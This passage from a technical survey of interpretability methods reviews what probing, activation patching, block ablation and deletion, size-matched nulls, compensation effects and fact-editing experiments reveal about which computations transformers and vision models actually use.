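To find out what the model uses, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the $D$ token in selected blocks and left everything else in place.

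| Blocks in which the output positions could not attend to the $D$ token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

The model depends most on attention in block 1, which uses the state that block 0 produced. The quotients are easiest to decode after block 2, but they are already easy to decode from the earlier state, so this test could not rule them out.

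Another test, a form of activation patching, could show whether the output positions took the quotient from the $D$ token. The researchers ran the model on one prompt, but in every block they replaced the keys and values that the output positions received from the $D$ token with those from a second prompt. Suppose the first prompt asks for digit 1 of 255 in base 16 and the second asks for digit 1 of 100 in the same base. The quotients are about 15.9 and 6.25. If the output positions took the quotient from the $D$ token, the swap should change the answer from 15 to 6.

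When the information swapped in at the $D$ token came from a second prompt that differed only in $N$, or only in $B$, the models gave the original answer every time. When the second prompt differed only in $D$, they gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore take the digit position from the $D$ token but not the quotients. This is strong evidence because the swap replaces everything the heads receive from that token, however the model encodes it.

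Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task without the others. About a fifth of the connections were enough for 93.40% accuracy. In these circuits, information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output positions mostly by separate routes. Of the 18 routes found in at least one of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three.

They limit their claim to the routes they tested. They did not work out how the output positions turn $N$, $B$ and $D$ into an answer, and the model may still carry out some version of the formula there. Their search found one sufficient set of connections, which need not be the smallest or the only one. They suggest that the unused quantities might exist because each block applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that helps at the output positions may also produce related quantities at the $D$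 token.

### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

Even when a model does use a property, the direction that decodes it best may have no effect on the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this problem to directions along which the states barely vary. They describe the states by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the states vary along them. The probe's weight on each component is

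$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\mathrm{var} + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the property, $\mathrm{var}$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is an optional penalty on large weights.

Suppose the property has a variance of 1. A probe without a penalty gives a weight of 0.25 to a component with variance 4 and covariance 1 with the property. It gives a weight of 5 to a component with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.0005, even though that component's correlation with the property is only 0.05, which could easily be chance in a small sample. With a penalty of $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the two weights become 0.24 and 0.005.

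Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B. They took the state for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value from another person's state, and checked whether the model's prediction moved to the other person's decade. With the unpenalized probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalized probe fitted the birth years less closely but reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained to change the prediction reduced it to 6.4.

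The unpenalized probe predicted worse than the penalized probe on new names, so testing it on them would have raised suspicion. But this check failed in a second experiment, on a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. The unpenalized probe predicted new data about ten times better than the penalized probe, yet intervening with it still had almost no effect on the model's output. Using the penalty doesn't remove the need for interventions either, because the researchers used interventions to choose its size.

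The gap between the information present and the information used can also be a matter of degree. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to judge factual statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the states into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Over five repeats with resampled data, removing features high on both lists flipped 10.5% of answers on average,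 compared with 5.9% for features high only for the probe, so the latter mattered less to the model but still had some effect.

Probe accuracy also doesn't always show where a model uses information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports perfect probe accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, although causal influence was concentrated around layer 5.

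### Information that is used but hard to find

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that probe accuracy can be a poor guide to what information a model uses. It studies a vision transformer that counts objects. The model keeps one vector for each patch of the image and predicts the count from an additional summary vector. In the final layers, a probe on an object's patch gave the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's vector with one from another image did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet replacing the vector could change the answer from one object to two. Choosing layers by probe accuracy would therefore have missed those in which the object patches affected the prediction.

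In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to compute two features so that they could compare how strongly each appeared in its activations. The network was a four-layer MLP rather than a transformer, and its input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

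$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2.$$

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a network learned to report both an easy feature and a hard feature without error on new inputs. The paper reports that in the last hidden layer, from which a single linear step produces both answers, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

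Variance measures how large a signal is, not whether a later step can use it. Suppose a state is $(10e, h)$, where $e$ and $h$ are each 1 or −1. Then $e$ accounts for 99% of the variance, but the next layer can recover $h$ exactly from the second entry. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the trained network used both signals. They could flip the answer for either feature by adding a vector along its direction, without changing the answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller vector.

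Common ways of simplifying activations would still have hidden the hard feature. When the researchers plotted the two largest principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. With only those two components kept, the network still computed the easy feature correctly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature.

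Lampinen and colleagues found two main reasons for the imbalance. First, networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is true, for example, it can compute "either, but not both" or "$X$ without $Y$, or $Y$ without $X$". These methods leave different intermediate patterns, and measuring only the final feature misses them. When the researchers counted every pattern of the relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

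Similar imbalances appeared in transformers and image models, but the easiest feature did not always dominate. In some image networks with residual connections, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, even though the networks learned colour first. A researcher therefore can't correct for the imbalance by assuming that small signals represent hard features.

### Why similar activations can come from different computations

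The imbalance also distorts comparisons between models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between a model's states for each pair of inputs, then correlates these distances with those from another model. For example, suppose three models have states $(10e, h)$, $(10e, 0)$ and $(0, h)$. Across the four combinations of $e$ and $h$, the first model's distances have a correlation of almost exactly 1 with the second's and about −0.5 with the third's. RSA would suggest that the first model computes only $e$.

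Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found in *What Shapes Feature Representations?* that models trained on both easy and hard features most resembled models that used only the easy one. In the later experiments, some networks trained only on hard features resembled networks that computed easier features more than they resembled other networks trained on the same hard features. Gahtan and colleagues compared block states using CKA, which is related to the method used in these experiments, so two states could have a high CKA even if their contents differ in important ways.

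Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how little activations can reveal about a computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, the computer can combine the encrypted forms of 3 and 4 into a new encrypted number that decrypts to 7. In a longer calculation, every intermediate result is present, but in a form designed to be unreadable. A linear probe would find none of these values, even though the system is computing with them in an orderly way.

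Homomorphic encryption proves that computation does not require readable intermediate results, but it is not evidence that language models' intermediate results are unreadable. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such limits may push learned systems towards simpler formats.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers argue more generally against decomposing the activations at one place without considering how the model uses them. They expect such a decomposition to find features of the activations, which help describe how the vectors are distributed, rather than features of the model, which are the quantities its later steps use.

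Suppose a model calculates something from two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In the data, the points $(x, y)$ always lie on a complicated curve, but the model's calculation doesn't use this relationship. The model's activations will also lie on a curve, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the model has learned to use it. Real text contains far more regularities than any model can use, and many of them will appear in the activations.

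A model may use the same information as the analyst but divide it up differently. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder could describe a red square with one feature, "red square", or with two, "red" and "square". It will tend to learn the single feature because its training favours descriptions with few active features. Both descriptions fit the same activations, so which one matches the computation depends only on how the later layers use them.

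The problem also arises inside a block. Suppose an MLP approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons:

$$x^2 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{10} c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i x + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The ten neuron values form a vector, and the output depends on only one direction in that ten-dimensional space, given by the weights $c_i$. Anything the neurons produce at right angles to this direction is a by-product. An analysis of the neuron values alone has no reason to single out the right direction, because the $c_i$ are in the MLP's second matrix.

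If an MLP computed only one function, a researcher could look up the weights. But a large MLP might compute 80,000 functions with 40,000 neurons, so their directions overlap and are hard to separate. Recording activations inside the block is not enough to separate them, because the researcher also needs to know what the next step does with those activations.

These examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often real analyses go wrong. The complete-state claim is that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, which is one argument for still starting an analysis there. But the raw list of 4,096 numbers at each position contains the same information and explains very little. The hard part is dividing the numbers up the way the model does, which requires information about later steps.

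For some purposes, it is useful to know that a state represents a red square even if the model handles "red" and "square" separately. A researcher could also work out the effect of "red" by combining the effects of "red square" and "red circle". But to understand how the model computes its answer, the researcher also needs to know whether it uses one variable or two.

### What causal checks can settle

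Interventions can help separate features the model uses from patterns that are only in the data. If changing a feature changes the output in the expected way, the model probably uses at least part of that feature. This doesn't prove that the feature is one of the model's own units, since changing a "red square" feature would also affect a model that represents colour and shape separately. A lack of effect is even harder to interpret.

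Removing a probe's direction and measuring the model's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the model uses a value or whether the block output still contains it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. Suppose the model stores the same value twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first entry. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still recover $y$ perfectly from the second entry. If the later layers use the second entry, the model's answers won't change, even though the model needs $y$. If they use the first, accuracy will collapse, even though $y$ is still available.

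Jiang found this redundancy in small transformers and other sequence models. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, newly trained probes recovered the original accuracy. Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe could beat chance or the number of directions reached a limit. One task was to report whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones so far. On this task, removing a single direction reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced the four-layer transformer's accuracy above chance by 94.5%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by 0.1%. Some of the information remained even then, and the method can't rule out nonlinear copies.

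*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies two-layer models that had to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode the depth of nesting, but in harder versions of the task, removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match reduced accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. Further interventions on the queries and keys indicated that the directions for depth and distance help determine where the head attends. The information may therefore matter because it affects attention, even though removing it from the residual stream has little effect on the answer.

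Interventions also require a candidate feature, which researchers usually find with probes, principal components or clustering. Lampinen and colleagues warn that these methods may miss a weak signal, which would then never be tested causally. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the others and make that feature look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and checking which parts of it the known features explain. In the network with two outputs, this check would quickly reveal that a feature is missing, because changing the easy feature never changes the answer about the four inputs. A language model has far more behaviours to explain, and no one has a complete list of them.

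## Replacing, removing and reordering blocks

In an intervention, a researcher changes something inside a model while it runs and measures how the output changes. This tests the contribution claim more directly than measuring, decoding or probing a vector. But the result also depends on what replaces a block's output and on how the rest of the model responds to the change.

### What each intervention changes

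To patch an activation, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and substitutes the stored output for the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Patching tests only what differs between the two prompts. A component that favours city names after "is in" has much the same output in both runs, so patching it would change little even if the component is important.

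Ablation replaces the output with something unrelated to the prompt.

| Intervention | Replacement | What the change in the output measures |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output from a chosen second prompt | The effect of what differs between the prompts |
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | The effect of the whole output |
| Mean ablation | The average output over many texts | The effect of what is specific to this text |
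| Resample ablation | The output from a randomly chosen text | The same, using a vector the component really produces |
| Skipping a block | $u_l = 0$, so $h_{l+1} = h_l$ | The effect of the block's whole update |
| Swapping neighbours | Block $l+1$ runs before block $l$ | How much the order matters |

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results. Suppose the toy block is the last in its model, so that its update $(0, 1)$ gives "Paris" a 94% chance, and suppose its average update over all texts is $(0, 0.9)$. Zero ablation cuts the chance of "Paris" to 50%, but mean ablation cuts it only to 93%. The block matters to this prediction, but mostly because it adds a constant that doesn't depend on the text.

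Swapping keeps both blocks but changes what each one receives. Writing $u_l(h)$ for the update that block $l$ computes from states $h$, the two orders give

$$\text{normal:}\quad h_l + u_l(h_l) + u_{l+1}\bigl(h_l + u_l(h_l)\bigr),$$

$$\text{swapped:}\quad h_l + u_{l+1}(h_l) + u_l\bigl(h_l + u_{l+1}(h_l)\bigr).$$

Running two blocks in either order gives the same result if neither block's update depends on the other's. A swap that does little damage therefore suggests that the blocks work largely independently, or that their dependence on each other hardly affects the prediction.

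### Patching every position or one position

When Qasim and colleagues patched the block states at every position, the answer changed no matter which depth they patched, because the patch moved the whole computation from one run to the other. This kind of experiment can't show that one block matters more than another.

Patching a single position replaces the state there and keeps the original states at the other positions. If replacing the state at the last token of the landmark's name after block 5 changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", later blocks must use something stored at that position. If the same replacement after block 25 doesn't change the answer, but replacing the state at the final position does, then attention has moved the information from the name to the end of the prompt between those depths.

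Patching the state after block 5 can locate information but not the block that produced it, because that state includes all the earlier updates. To test block 5 itself, the researcher has to patch only its update $u_5$, or one of that update's two parts, and leave the rest of the sum unchanged.

### Deleting layers from image networks

The idea that a network might still work without one of its blocks comes from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks from trained networks without retraining them. Deleting any one of the 15 layers of VGG, a network without residual connections, reduced its performance to chance. Deleting a block from a 54-block residual network hardly changed its performance, unless the block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution.

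They explain the difference by writing the residual network out in full. With two blocks, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\bigl(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\bigr).$$

A signal can pass through both blocks, through either one, or through neither, which makes four paths. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. VGG has a single path, and deleting any layer breaks it. Veit and colleagues also deleted many blocks at once and shuffled their order. The error rose smoothly in both cases, as it would in a committee that loses its members one by one. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, the network still misclassified only about a fifth of the images. (Guessing among the dataset's ten categories would misclassify nine in ten.)

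The count of paths isn't strictly literal. The last term of the equation doesn't separate into one vector that came through $f_1$ and another that skipped it, because $f_2$ is nonlinear. Deleting $f_1$ also changes what $f_2$ computes, and we know only from the experiments that the change was small in these networks.

### Deleting and swapping transformer blocks

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each block in turn and swapped each pair of adjacent blocks. They then measured the KL divergence from the original model's probabilities and how often the most likely next token stayed the same, using text from the Pile, a large collection of documents.

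The models retained 72 to 95% of their original top predictions without any retraining, a range that the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also reports. This range almost certainly excludes the first block, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model and made predictions very uncertain, rather than fixing them on one wrong word. Swapping the last two blocks did similar damage in some models, but not in GPT-2. Deleting middle blocks did little harm, and swapping them did even less. Belrose and colleagues had also found, by deleting layers one at a time, that only the first was crucial and that removing any other barely raised perplexity. In later tests by Gahtan and colleagues, however, deleting any single layer from one of the models raised its perplexity by more than 10%.

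The uneven damage led Lad and colleagues to propose four stages of inference, which they supported with measurements on 16 models from five families.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features such as a word's meaning in context | Probes for word meaning do best in middle layers, where the logit lens still gives uncertain predictions |
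| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and tokens that no longer fit | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become more common, and MLP outputs get longer |

For the first stage, they found a head in Pythia 2.8B that carries information from the earlier pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece. For the third, they trained probes to predict from groups of neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of token-promoting neurons did better than any one neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. For the fourth, they ran each of five neighbouring layers twice. Repeating layers in the second half of the model made its predictions more certain, and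 repeating those at 80 to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

The deletion results show where these models are fragile, but they provide much less evidence about what each stage does. Most of the evidence for the stages' functions comes from probes, the logit lens and neuron counts, none of which shows what the model uses. The repetition experiment is an exception, because it changes the model and tests a prediction of the hypothesis. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate, and note that one layer may take part in several stages and that individual tokens may differ from the average.

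### Tasks on which deletion hurts

Lad and colleagues used HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA, which test common sense, school science and predicting a passage's last word. None of these benchmarks requires a long chain of steps. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024), a paper on adding knowledge to models, examined layer removal in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and found a very different result on harder tasks. After layers were deleted or inserted, accuracy was zero on GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, and on HumanEval, which tests code writing. The researchers therefore had to use two multiple-choice benchmarks to compare the effects of removing different layers, and found that the early layers mattered most.

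A damaged model can agree with the original on most single tokens and still fail completely on long answers. If it chose the same token as the original 95% of the time, independently at each step, it would reproduce a 100-token solution only about 0.6% of the time. The real figure would differ, since some changed tokens are harmless and errors tend to cluster. But one wrong number early in a solution can make everything after it wrong, while a multiple-choice question often depends on a single prediction.

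It is unclear whether the models lost the ability to reason in particular or to do any task with a long answer. A fairer comparison would match the tasks for answer length and vary only the number of reasoning steps. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that the middle blocks are dispensable is supported only for next-token prediction and easy benchmarks.

### Separating a block's content from the size of the disturbance

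When deleting or replacing a block's output damages the model, the cause may be the size of the change to the residual stream rather than the loss of the block's information. Some places in a network may be sensitive to any change of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*.

MambaVision is a family of image classifiers whose blocks mix information between positions with either attention or Mamba, an alternative that passes a running summary along the sequence. Kousar and Zia ablated only this mixing sublayer and left the block's MLP in place. Their results therefore concern the vision-model equivalent of $a_l$, not the removal of a whole block from a language model.

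If a mixer's output is $x$ and its average over 256 reference images is $\bar x$, mean ablation adds the vector

$$\Delta = \bar x - x$$

to the stream. The control, called a size-matched null, adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. The disturbance has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer has anything to do with what the mixer computed. The content effect is the difference in damage, in percentage points of accuracy:

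$$C = \text{accuracy under the null} - \text{accuracy under the real ablation}.$$

If the mean update in the toy model is zero, ablating the block adds $(0, -1)$ and the shuffled version adds $(-1, 0)$. Ablation cuts the chance of "Paris" from 94% to 50%, while the shuffled version raises it to 96%. Here the damage depends on the content of the missing vector, specifically its direction.

MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three models, gave the opposite result. Kousar and Zia tested its 12 mixers on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten shuffles for each mixer. Single ablations reduced accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 points, and the shuffled nulls reduced it by almost the same amounts. Averaged over the mixers, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The mixer that appeared most important under ordinary ablation had a loss of 1.13 points,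 but shuffled disturbances at the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points.

Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two attention-only models, to check that it could detect content at all.

| | MambaVision-T | Swin-T | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage from one ablation (points) | 0.34 | 1.66 | 2.10 |
| Most by which a real ablation did more damage | 0.19 | 1.01 | 4.22 |
| Most by which a null did more damage | 0.16 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
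| Content effects relative to damage | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

In DeiT-Small's second layer, the real ablation reduced performance by 9.7 points and the null by 5.4, which gives the content effect of 4.2. In its first layer, the null caused the larger drop, 10.1 points compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Effects of opposite sign cancel in an average, so DeiT-Small's average content effect was only −0.11 points. MambaVision-T's average is therefore informative only because its individual effects are also small.

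The last row of the table compares the typical size of the content effects with the typical damage, corrected for noise. A value of zero would mean that the nulls reproduced every mixer's damage. MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T on this measure, which means that much of what sets it apart is how little harm losing one mixer does. The results also depend on the metric, because ablations in MambaVision-T often changed the model's confidence in the correct class, by amounts that differed from the nulls, without much changing that class's rank.

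Shuffling can put large numbers into entries that are normally small, which may be why the null did so much damage in DeiT-Small's first layer. Kousar and Zia therefore tried a second null, which keeps the size of every entry but flips signs at random, and found nearly the same average for MambaVision-T. They also replaced each output with the mixer's output on another image. As expected, this did more damage than mean ablation, because two independent samples are about $\sqrt 2$ times as far from each other as one sample is from the mean. The ranking of the mixers stayed almost the same.

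The content effect also depends on image quality. When Kousar and Zia added visual noise to the images, removing one early Mamba mixer lowered performance by 4.1 points more than its null did. On clean images, the same mixer showed no significant content effect.

### Removing groups of blocks

Removing mixers one at a time in MambaVision badly understates their combined effect. Removing all six attention mixers from MambaVision-T caused a loss of 20.6 points, while the losses from removing each one separately add up to about 3. Removing all six Mamba mixers caused a loss of 3.9 points, compared with a sum of about 1.1.

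Disturbances in several blocks might add up just because they point the same way. Kousar and Zia accounted for this by applying the same shuffle to all the mixers in a stage of the network, which keeps the disturbances aligned. Each number below is the loss from removing a group, divided by the sum of the losses from removing each member alone.

| Model | Mixers removed | Real ablation | Aligned null |
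|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | Mamba | 3.67 | 1.62 |
| MambaVision-T | Attention | 6.96 | 2.52 |
| MambaVision-S | Mamba | 4.04 | 1.87 |
| MambaVision-S | Attention | 5.20 | 2.05 |
| MambaVision-B | Mamba | 4.76 | 1.59 |
| MambaVision-B | Attention | 8.44 | 1.39 |

Alignment explains part of the excess, but the groups clearly carry information that the network needs. Pairs gave much weaker evidence. Nine of the 66 pairs in MambaVision-T caused a significantly larger loss when ablated together than separately, and all nine consisted of two mixers of the same type. Kousar and Zia compared the losses for the four strongest pairs with an aligned null, and only one pair exceeded it.

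Freezing the settings that let a Mamba mixer adapt to its input produced the same pattern. Freezing them in one mixer worsened performance by at most 0.23 points, while freezing them in every mixer removed 20 to 32% of what the Mamba mixers contribute, depending on model size.

The comparison between Mamba and attention mixers is harder to interpret because the Mamba mixers come first and the attention mixers last within each stage of MambaVision, so a difference between types could be due to depth. It is also uncertain how far the findings extend to language models, though the method would be easy to apply to them, since it needs only one extra run per shuffle.

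### When later components compensate

A group can matter more than its members partly because the remaining components respond when others are removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured such responses in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared the direct and total effects of changing each attention and MLP sublayer's output. The direct effect is the change in the answer's score when only that sublayer's output changes. The total effect also includes the effects of later sublayers' responses.

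For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a sublayer was smaller than the sublayer's own contribution, although one would expect it to be larger because ablation may also disrupt later sublayers. Ablating the attention sublayer in layer 18, for example, caused the one in layer 20 to add more to the answer's score than usual. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Many later MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less after an ablation.

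The toy block has a small version of the MLP response. Attention adds $(0, 3)$, which raises the score of "Paris" by 4.22. The MLP subtracts 2 whenever the second entry is positive, which lowers the score by 2.81. Without attention's output, the second entry is zero and the MLP subtracts nothing. The score therefore falls by about 1.4 instead of 4.2, because the change in the MLP's output offsets two thirds of the loss.

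In the middle layers of the real model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. In layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated attention sublayer explained 92% of the variation in the later response. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while ablating the last layers had little besides a direct effect, because few sublayers remained to respond.

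Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, might teach it to keep backups, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout. They speculate that training itself sometimes breaks a component, which would favor networks that can cope with the loss, but they did not test this. They argue that ablation still gives some information because compensation is usually partial. They also warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to be robust to losing it. If that is right, ranking components by total effect will tend to undervalue the most important ones.

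Neighbouring blocks in many models interact in this way even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the updates of successive blocks. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, it was typically between −0.3 and −0.15 over the first two thirds of the stack, so each block reversed part of the previous block's update. Blocks further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on. The high CKA that Gahtan and colleagues found between neighbouring updates is consistent with this result, because CKA stays the same when every vector in one set is negated.

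To see whether a block responds to its predecessor, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the predecessor's update $u_l$ by different amounts before passing it on:

$$h_l + (1 + \alpha)\,u_l, \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The next block opposed the update $u_l$ more strongly when the researchers enlarged it and less strongly when they shrank it, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the update ($\alpha = -1$), the next block's output pointed partly in the direction of the missing update, most clearly in the early layers. They caution that removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so this response may have a different cause.

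Using the next block's derivatives, they found that it opposes its predecessor's update selectively, fully cancelling some of the main directions and reinforcing others. They interpret this as one block adding several candidate features and the next, with more context, removing those that don't fit. They did not test this idea, and the pattern can't explain every case of robustness, because GPT-2 tolerates deletions but does not show the pattern.

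### Finding where a fact is and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that an MLP shown to hold a fact is the natural place to change it. The test used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that the model could state correctly.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given a prompt that places the Space Needle in the city of, the model completes it with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but restores some MLP outputs from the clean one, and calculates how much of the lost probability returns:

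$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If restoring an output brought the probability back to 0.5, that output's tracing effect would be 0.54. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together. Hase and colleagues restored five at a time, so their value for layer 6 covers layers 4 to 8 and doesn't isolate the effect of any one block.

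Hase and colleagues edited facts with ROME, a method that makes a small change to the second matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Earlier work had picked layers for ROME from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. For individual facts, Hase and colleagues found that the tracing effect at layer 6 had a slightly negative correlation with the success of an edit there (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

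Part of the reason may be that ROME succeeds at almost every layer. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little other variation for tracing to predict. But this success is also evidence against the assumption, because editing a layer can change an answer even where tracing shows no sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues found the same mismatch between tracing and editing with other editing methods, models and datasets.

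Hase and colleagues also looked for a version of the task in which localization would help. The closest match was making the model give the correct answer despite a noisy prompt, as causal tracing does. Tracing effects correlated with success on this version, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing layers by their tracing effects. The researchers still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where information is located. Their result shows that successful editing can't confirm a localization, but it doesn't settle whether the localization was right.

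### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for why editing works in so many places. It came from studying a finer form of patching, which replaces an activation's value along one direction and leaves the rest alone. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations on prompts A and B, and $v$ is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

$$x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v.$$

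Such a patch can change the answer from B's to A's even if $v$ is not where the model represents the difference. Suppose there are two neurons, and the next step uses only the second. The first neuron distinguishes the prompts and the second doesn't respond to either, so $x_A = (1, 0)$ and $x_B = (-1, 0)$. Patching $x_B$ along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$, gives $(0, 1)$. This activates the second neuron and changes the output, even though neither prompt would have activated that neuron without the patch.

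Patching both neurons together exposes the illusion, because it turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, which leaves the second neuron at zero and the output unchanged. The misleading direction is a combination of a direction that varies with the prompt but has no effect and another that could affect the output but is inactive.

An MLP's neurons allow many such combinations. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP's second matrix maps 12,288 numbers to 4,096, so at least 8,192 independent directions in the neuron values have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where a model must work out which of two people in a sentence received something. An automatic search in one MLP chose a direction that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task.

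Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that the direction is real because the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel and the patch releases one of them. They accept that this account describes the same mathematics, but they argue that such a direction probably exists in every MLP between two components that exchange a feature through the stream.

They also prove that patching along one direction has approximately the same effect as a ROME-style edit. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that never stored the fact, which would explain Hase and colleagues' results.

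Patching a direction can still work. In the same task, Makelov and colleagues found another direction that did represent the positions of the names, and confirmed it with further experiments on how the model used it. They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than directions in an MLP's neuron activations. Patching whole block states or updates avoids the illusion because it replaces every direction at once.

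### Interpreting a small or a large effect

A small effect from deleting one block is weak evidence that the block does little, and a large effect is only somewhat better evidence that its information matters. In both cases, a further experiment can rule out some alternative explanations.

| Result | Alternative explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Small effect | Later components made up for the loss | Compare their direct effects with and without the ablation |
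| Small effect | Other blocks supply the same information | Remove the blocks as a group, with an aligned null |
| Small effect | The test didn't require the block | Try long answers, harder problems or unusual inputs |
| Large effect | The model is sensitive to any disturbance there | Use a size-matched null |
| Large effect | Later blocks rely on a constant part of the output | Compare zero ablation with mean ablation |

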